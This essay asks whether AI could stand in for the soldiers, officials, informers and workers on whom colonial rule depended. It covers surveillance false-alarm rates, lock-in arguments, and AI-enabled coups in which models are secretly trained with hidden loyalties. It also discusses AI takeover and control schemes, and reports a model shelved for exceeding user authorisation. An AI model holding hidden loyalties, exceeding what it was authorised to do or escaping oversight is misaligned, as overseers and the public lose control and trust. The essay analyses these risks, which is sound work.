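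Drones have favoured defenders near a front line but have not consistently favoured the poorer side. Both armies in Ukraine are adding software that guides a drone to its target after jamming cuts off the pilot, which could make better AI more valuable. Even cheap weapons depend on suppliers. Ukraine assembles most of its drones at home, but many of the motors, magnets and electronics come from China, which tightened its export controls on drone parts in September 2024.

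## Could AI replace the people on whom colonial rule depended?

A country that used a large lead in AI to take control of others would then have to govern them. Britain was far richer than India and far better armed than any Indian movement, but it could never run India without Indians. Colonial rule needed soldiers who obeyed, officials and informers who knew the country, workers who paid their taxes, voters at home who tolerated the cost, and later leaders who kept the policy. In the twentieth century, each of these groups stopped cooperating in at least one empire.

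A ruler with AI might last longer if machines did these people's work and never refused. AI systems in 2026 can do some of this work, mainly surveillance and record-keeping. The rest would require machines that nobody has built yet.

### Soldiers

Colonized people made up most of the soldiers in many colonial armies, so governments had to worry about their loyalty. Britain's commander-in-chief in India cancelled the punishment of Indian National Army officers in 1946 because he feared a mutiny, and Portugal's own officers ended its dictatorship in 1974. An automated army would remove the danger of disloyal troops if it could take and hold territory, supply itself and obey its government throughout.

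Existing weapons replace only some of the people needed to fight. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People still steered the machines from a distance, and others armed and repaired them.

Holding territory is harder than attacking it. Britain could bomb Iraqi villages in the 1920s but could not govern them from the air, and drones cannot govern territory today. In Kenya in the 1950s, the security forces searched houses, moved families and guarded camps. No army has shown robots that can do this work without human help.

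AI could reduce the number of soldiers an army needs long before it could replace them all. Britain used about 107,000 soldiers and police in Malaya. If one person could supervise 50 machines, each as useful as a soldier or police officer, about 2,100 people could do the same job. A government could choose 2,100 people for their loyalty and pay them very well. But each of them could do more harm by refusing orders, and the government would still need workers to run the factories, generate electricity and make spare parts for the machines. Those workers could also strike.

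### Officials and informers

Colonial officials relied on chiefs, headmen and interpreters because they did not know who owned what, who had left the village or what people were saying. Language models already do some of this work by translating, summarising reports and searching records, though they do worse in languages with little written text. A government can also collect money without a headman if people keep it in banks. At Bardoli in 1928 officials had to seize buffaloes one farm at a time. In February 2022 Canada's government had banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest, which required neither AI nor sending an officer to anyone's door.

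Informers matter most during a revolt, because they help with the identification problem of telling insurgents from civilians. Surveillance software tries to solve it by combining phone records, camera images and other data and ranking people by how suspicious they look. How well this works depends mainly on false alarms:

share of flagged people who are guerrillas = *hg* ÷ (*hg* + *fc*)

Here *g* is the number of guerrillas and *c* the number of civilians. The software correctly flags a share *h* of the guerrillas and wrongly flags a share *f* of the civilians. Take a territory of 5 million people with 8,000 guerrillas, roughly like Malaya around 1950, and software that finds 90 per cent of them:

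| Civilians wrongly flagged | Number of civilians flagged | Number of guerrillas flagged | Guerrillas as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49,920 | 7,200 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,992 | 7,200 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 499 | 7,200 | 94% |

If software wrongly flagged one civilian in 100, police who arrested everyone it flagged would arrest seven civilians for each guerrilla. If Lyall and Wilson are right that indiscriminate arrests drive people to join insurgents, such software could make a revolt worse. Software that wrongly flagged only one civilian in 10,000 would remove most of the protection that guerrillas get from living among civilians. But guerrillas would adapt, for example by leaving their phones at home, so the error rate might not stay that low.

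The Chinese government's campaign in Xinjiang is the largest attempt so far. *China Cables* (2019), a collection of leaked official documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that in one week of June 2017 a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Nothing suggests that most of these people had planned violence, but a government that wants to frighten a whole population can tolerate many false alarms.

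The campaign also needed many people. In *Chen Quanguo* (2017), an article on the region's Communist Party chief, Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs that Xinjiang had advertised in the year to July 2017. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families. Software let the police do more, but they hired more staff to handle the extra work. China could hire them easily because its population is far larger than Xinjiang's.

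Faster identification can also mean less checking. *'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, cites Israeli intelligence officers who said a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target. Hamas was still the strongest armed group in much of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

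There is better evidence that AI can help suppress unarmed protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that places that had bought more of it later had fewer protests in conditions that usually produce them. But these governments already fully controlled their territory, and a colonial government that controlled only the towns would find it harder to install the cameras.

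### Workers, taxpayers and voters

Conquest lasted where settlers became the majority and the ruler did not need local labour. Robots could also remove that need, without any settlers. The mining company Rio Tinto already runs driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. About 300,000 South African miners went on strike in 1987, but a strike by local drivers could not stop Rio Tinto's driverless trucks. The company still employs thousands of people at its mines, though, and a mine is easy to automate because it has few roads and no passers-by.

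Poor countries would probably be among the last places where robots replaced workers, because wages there are low. A ruler who wanted cocoa or cotton from such a country would therefore depend on its people, who could still refuse to work, until robots became much cheaper.

Voters at home turned against colonial wars mainly when they had to pay for them and send their sons to fight. Remote weapons reduce that burden. The United States carried out some 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without risking a pilot. The Pew Research Center found in *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015) that 58 per cent of Americans approved of such strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. But the United States did not try to govern the areas it hit. An occupation would last longer and cost more, so voters might still turn against it unless AI had made their country so rich that they hardly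 noticed the expense.

Even if AI made colonial rule cheaper, a government would still need a reason to want a colony. Macmillan's officials found no large economic gain in either staying or leaving, and the government decided on political grounds. To hold a colony for centuries, a state would also need its future leaders to keep wanting it.

### The case for permanent rule

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue in detail that AGI could keep a government and its goals in place for millions of years. They discuss sovereign states and a possible world government, so applying their argument to colonies is an inference. They claim only that such stability is technically feasible, and discuss briefly whether anyone would choose to create it.

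*Lock-in* here means the point after which an important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change, because only a few of the many outcomes once possible still have any real chance. The feature could be a dictator's ideology, but it could also be a ban on certain weapons or a rule that people decide things by voting.

They begin with four reasons why governments have fallen in the past, and argue that none of them must apply in future.

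Foreign intervention is the most obvious source of instability. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Outsiders can also unsettle a state just by being richer or better armed, as when an American fleet reached Japan in 1853 and persuaded its government to take up guns again. Colonial examples of foreign intervention include the Chinese artillery at Dien Bien Phu and the American threats to the Dutch. AGI would not directly remove this source of instability, but a world government would. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the absence of a world government so far proves little, because one has been technically possible only for a short time.

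Ageing and death bring in new leaders and new generations with different views. AI systems need not die, and better medicine might stop people from ageing. It is unclear how much difference this would make. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Portugal's history supports Sandberg's view, since Salazar's successor kept fighting in Africa for almost six years.

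New technologies can also favour new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Newspapers and radio helped nationalists reach people across a colony. Finnveden and colleagues expect such effects to matter only while rival groups are fairly evenly matched, because no invention would let a weak group overtake one that was far enough ahead.

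Internal rebellion takes two forms. Essential supporters such as soldiers may overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, which the government in Lisbon could no longer prevent in 1974. Rebels may also win even though the government's supporters resist them. AI that did the supporters' work would remove the first danger, and a large enough advantage in force would let the government defeat rebels of the second kind.

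#### Keeping the goal

A written constitution does not cover cases that its drafters did not foresee. A government with AGI could store its goals in an AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult that system about such cases centuries later.

Computers can protect such a system from damage by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a chance *p* of 1 per cent of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that engineers repair any bad copies at the end of the year. With three copies, the majority fails only if at least two go wrong together:

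chance of failure = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

With 11 copies, the chance is less than one in 2 billion. This assumes the copies fail independently, so an institution would have to keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake or fire could reach them all.

This protects the stored goal but not necessarily the behaviour of a machine that acts on it. An AI system that governs has to learn new facts, and learning might change its goals even if its hardware never makes an error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting working systems often to an earlier, well-tested state. Fresh copies of the original could decide the hard cases, and other copies could watch for signs of disloyalty. If some argument kept leading the systems to doubt their purpose, the institution could stop them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

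#### Watching everyone

The last part of the argument, about opponents, assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. These systems would run its army, power stations and factories, so people could not harm it by refusing to work. Opponents could harm it only by attacking it, and it would have the resources to watch for attacks.

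Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher. Eight powerful chips, which together can do roughly as much computing as a human brain by one estimate, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. Round-the-clock surveillance at that price would cost:

$10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600 per person per year

That is about six times the world's output per person. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so the same surveillance might cost between about $290 and $14,600 ten years later. Someone would also have to create software as capable as a human guard.

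An institution would probably need much less than this. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping its control. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about hacking, which might cause worldwide damage if one system ran everything.

They are most confident that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself, and less confident that AI can be made loyal and kept that way. Much of their argument concerns millions or even trillions of years, but a ruler would need only two centuries to outlast British rule in India. The ruler could start with enough control to survive a few decades and improve it gradually, so doubts about whether control could last trillions of years do little to ease the worry that AI could prolong colonial rule.

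### Loyal machines and coups

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has both helped and hurt governments. It helped save de Gaulle's government from the generals in Algiers in 1961, and it left Caetano's government almost undefended in Lisbon in 1974. If machines had replaced the soldiers, both outcomes would have depended on whose orders the machines' software accepted.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger, including in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. An insider at an AI company could secretly train models to serve him, and those models could pass the same loyalty on to the models they helped to build. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons. No one has carried out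 a coup in any of these ways, and most would need more capable AI than existed in 2026. But a plotter would not have to automate a whole army, because a few units can take a capital if the others do not intervene.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems. These measures would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide at home. They would protect a colony less, because colonial governments wrote their own laws. An AI that refused only illegal orders would have enforced the salt tax in India and the pass laws in Kenya.

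A government that wants to use AI also has to persuade the companies that make it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement with the department. Anthropic had something the state wanted, as chiefs and merchants did under colonial rule, but its influence was limited because the state could use a rival supplier.

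MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), say AI might very quickly bring challenges that include takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people would still think, meet and vote at their usual speed. India became independent 27 years after the Indian National Congress began its first mass campaign. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a government facing an equally long campaign would gain some 270 years' worth of new technology during it. They recommend preparing early, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

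### Machines that do not obey

All of this requires AI that reliably does what its owner wants, a property called *alignment*. Developers do not know how to guarantee it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

Finnveden and colleagues accept that the problem is unsolved but think a dominant institution would face an easier version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and the institution could ban everyone else's systems. It could therefore use slow, expensive AI that it had tested for years, without falling behind a competitor.

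That helps only an institution that is already dominant. While a country is still trying to get ahead, it has to use AI good enough to beat its rivals' AI, and it has reason to cut testing short. It might therefore win its lead with systems it did not fully understand, and give them control of its army before examining them. Finnveden and colleagues say that if nobody solves alignment before AGI is in wide use, there may be no time to solve it later. They expect that disloyal AI systems would then rule everyone, so people in the conquered country could not expect to gain from such a failure.

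A ruler may not need perfect obedience. Indian soldiers refused orders at Peshawar in 1930, yet British rule lasted another 17 years. Human disobedience usually starts in one place, so the government can send in other troops. Thousands of copies of one AI model, however, may share the same fault and might all fail in the same situation, in which case spare copies would offer no protection. A ruler could use several different models, much as the British mixed recruits from different communities, though this would be less convenient.

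### Rivals, successors and second thoughts

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, takes lock-in seriously but doubts part of the argument. He agrees that technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, new generations, natural disasters and a government's ignorance of what its people are doing. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, because two governments with perfect control at home could still attack each other.

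He gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. If progress were fast enough, the first country to automate research might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead. Defence might also be much easier than attack. Or the great powers might divide up territory and promise to leave one another alone.

The colonial powers did much the same in Berlin in 1884–85, and their restraint lasted until 1914. AI could make such a deal last longer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give them the military power to do so. Signatories could then no longer break the agreement when it suited them, as the Ottoman sultan and the British both tried to do in the First World War by inciting each other's subjects to revolt.

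If competition continued, the conquered might gain nothing from it. Karnofsky thinks competition could favour the most productive and aggressive societies in fairly predictable ways without making any ruler permanent, though he says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in. The Filipinos exchanged one empire for another after 1898. Rivalry helped colonized people after 1945 because two superpowers had reasons to support new states.

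The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews a book in which the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI could fix a society's values permanently, partly because software never has to die. Hanson answers that living forever does not keep values the same. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly, and software stops working properly as everything around it changes. A long-lived ruler also need not be dominant, since many immortal powers could compete. He thinks only one AI suddenly leaping far ahead of all others could come close to producing such dominance, and he doubts this will happen.

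The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because they change partly by replacing their people, and those people can't be reset to an earlier state. His point about software is stronger, because a ruling AI would have to either keep learning as the world changed or stop the world from changing. A government could safely stop progress only if no rival kept innovating, so its stability again depends on having no serious rivals at the start.

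Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could cause it. If governments created a world authority to stop one country from using AI to dominate the rest, whoever controlled that authority might be very hard to remove.

Even a ruler without rivals could face divisions at the top. Error correction can preserve an instruction to obey the president, but it cannot settle which of two claimants is president. Loyal machines might make such a dispute more violent, because neither side's forces would desert. The founders could avoid the problem by leaving final decisions to an AI, but they would then give up their own power.

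Rulers also change their minds. De Gaulle returned to power in 1958 with the support of people who wanted to keep Algeria French, but conceded its independence four years later. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. If rulers kept that power, an argument or a shift in sympathy could still end their rule. Moral arguments would then matter even where strikes did not, although on their own they had limited success in freeing large colonies.

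### If the ruler needs nobody

Colonial subjects got concessions largely because their rulers needed something from them, as the tax strike at Bardoli and the railway strike in French West Africa showed. If machines collected the revenue and ran the trains, people could still protest, but the government would lose little by ignoring them.

Similar reasoning may apply inside the ruling country. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* introduces Davidson's work with the claim that democracy first flourished because industrial states needed educated citizens to stay competitive, and that AGI could reverse this. The historical claim is much too simple, since industrial Germany and Japan were dictatorships or close to it in the 1930s. But citizens do gain bargaining power when the state needs them. French conscripts, for example, could make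 the war in Algeria hard to continue because the army depended on them.

A government whose income comes from oil rather than its people's work can leave most of them poor. In Equatorial Guinea, foreign companies have pumped large amounts of oil offshore since the 1990s. President Teodoro Obiang, in power since 1979, became very rich, while most of the population stayed poor. Norway also found oil, but it was already a democracy and put much of the money into a public fund. A ruler who does not need people's work may still treat them well, but their treatment then depends on his goodwill or on institutions that existed before the money came.

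AI would also change what a conqueror wanted. Labour would lose most of its value, while land, minerals and sites for power stations would keep theirs. The ruler might then have no reason to govern a distant population and might leave it alone. But if people lived on land that the ruler wanted, its interest would resemble that of the settlers in Nebraska and New South Wales. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution could in principle replace the whole population with loyal machines, though they regard this as far more extreme than stability would require. Colonial governments seldom had that choice, because in most colonies they could not collect taxes or harvest crops without the people they ruled.
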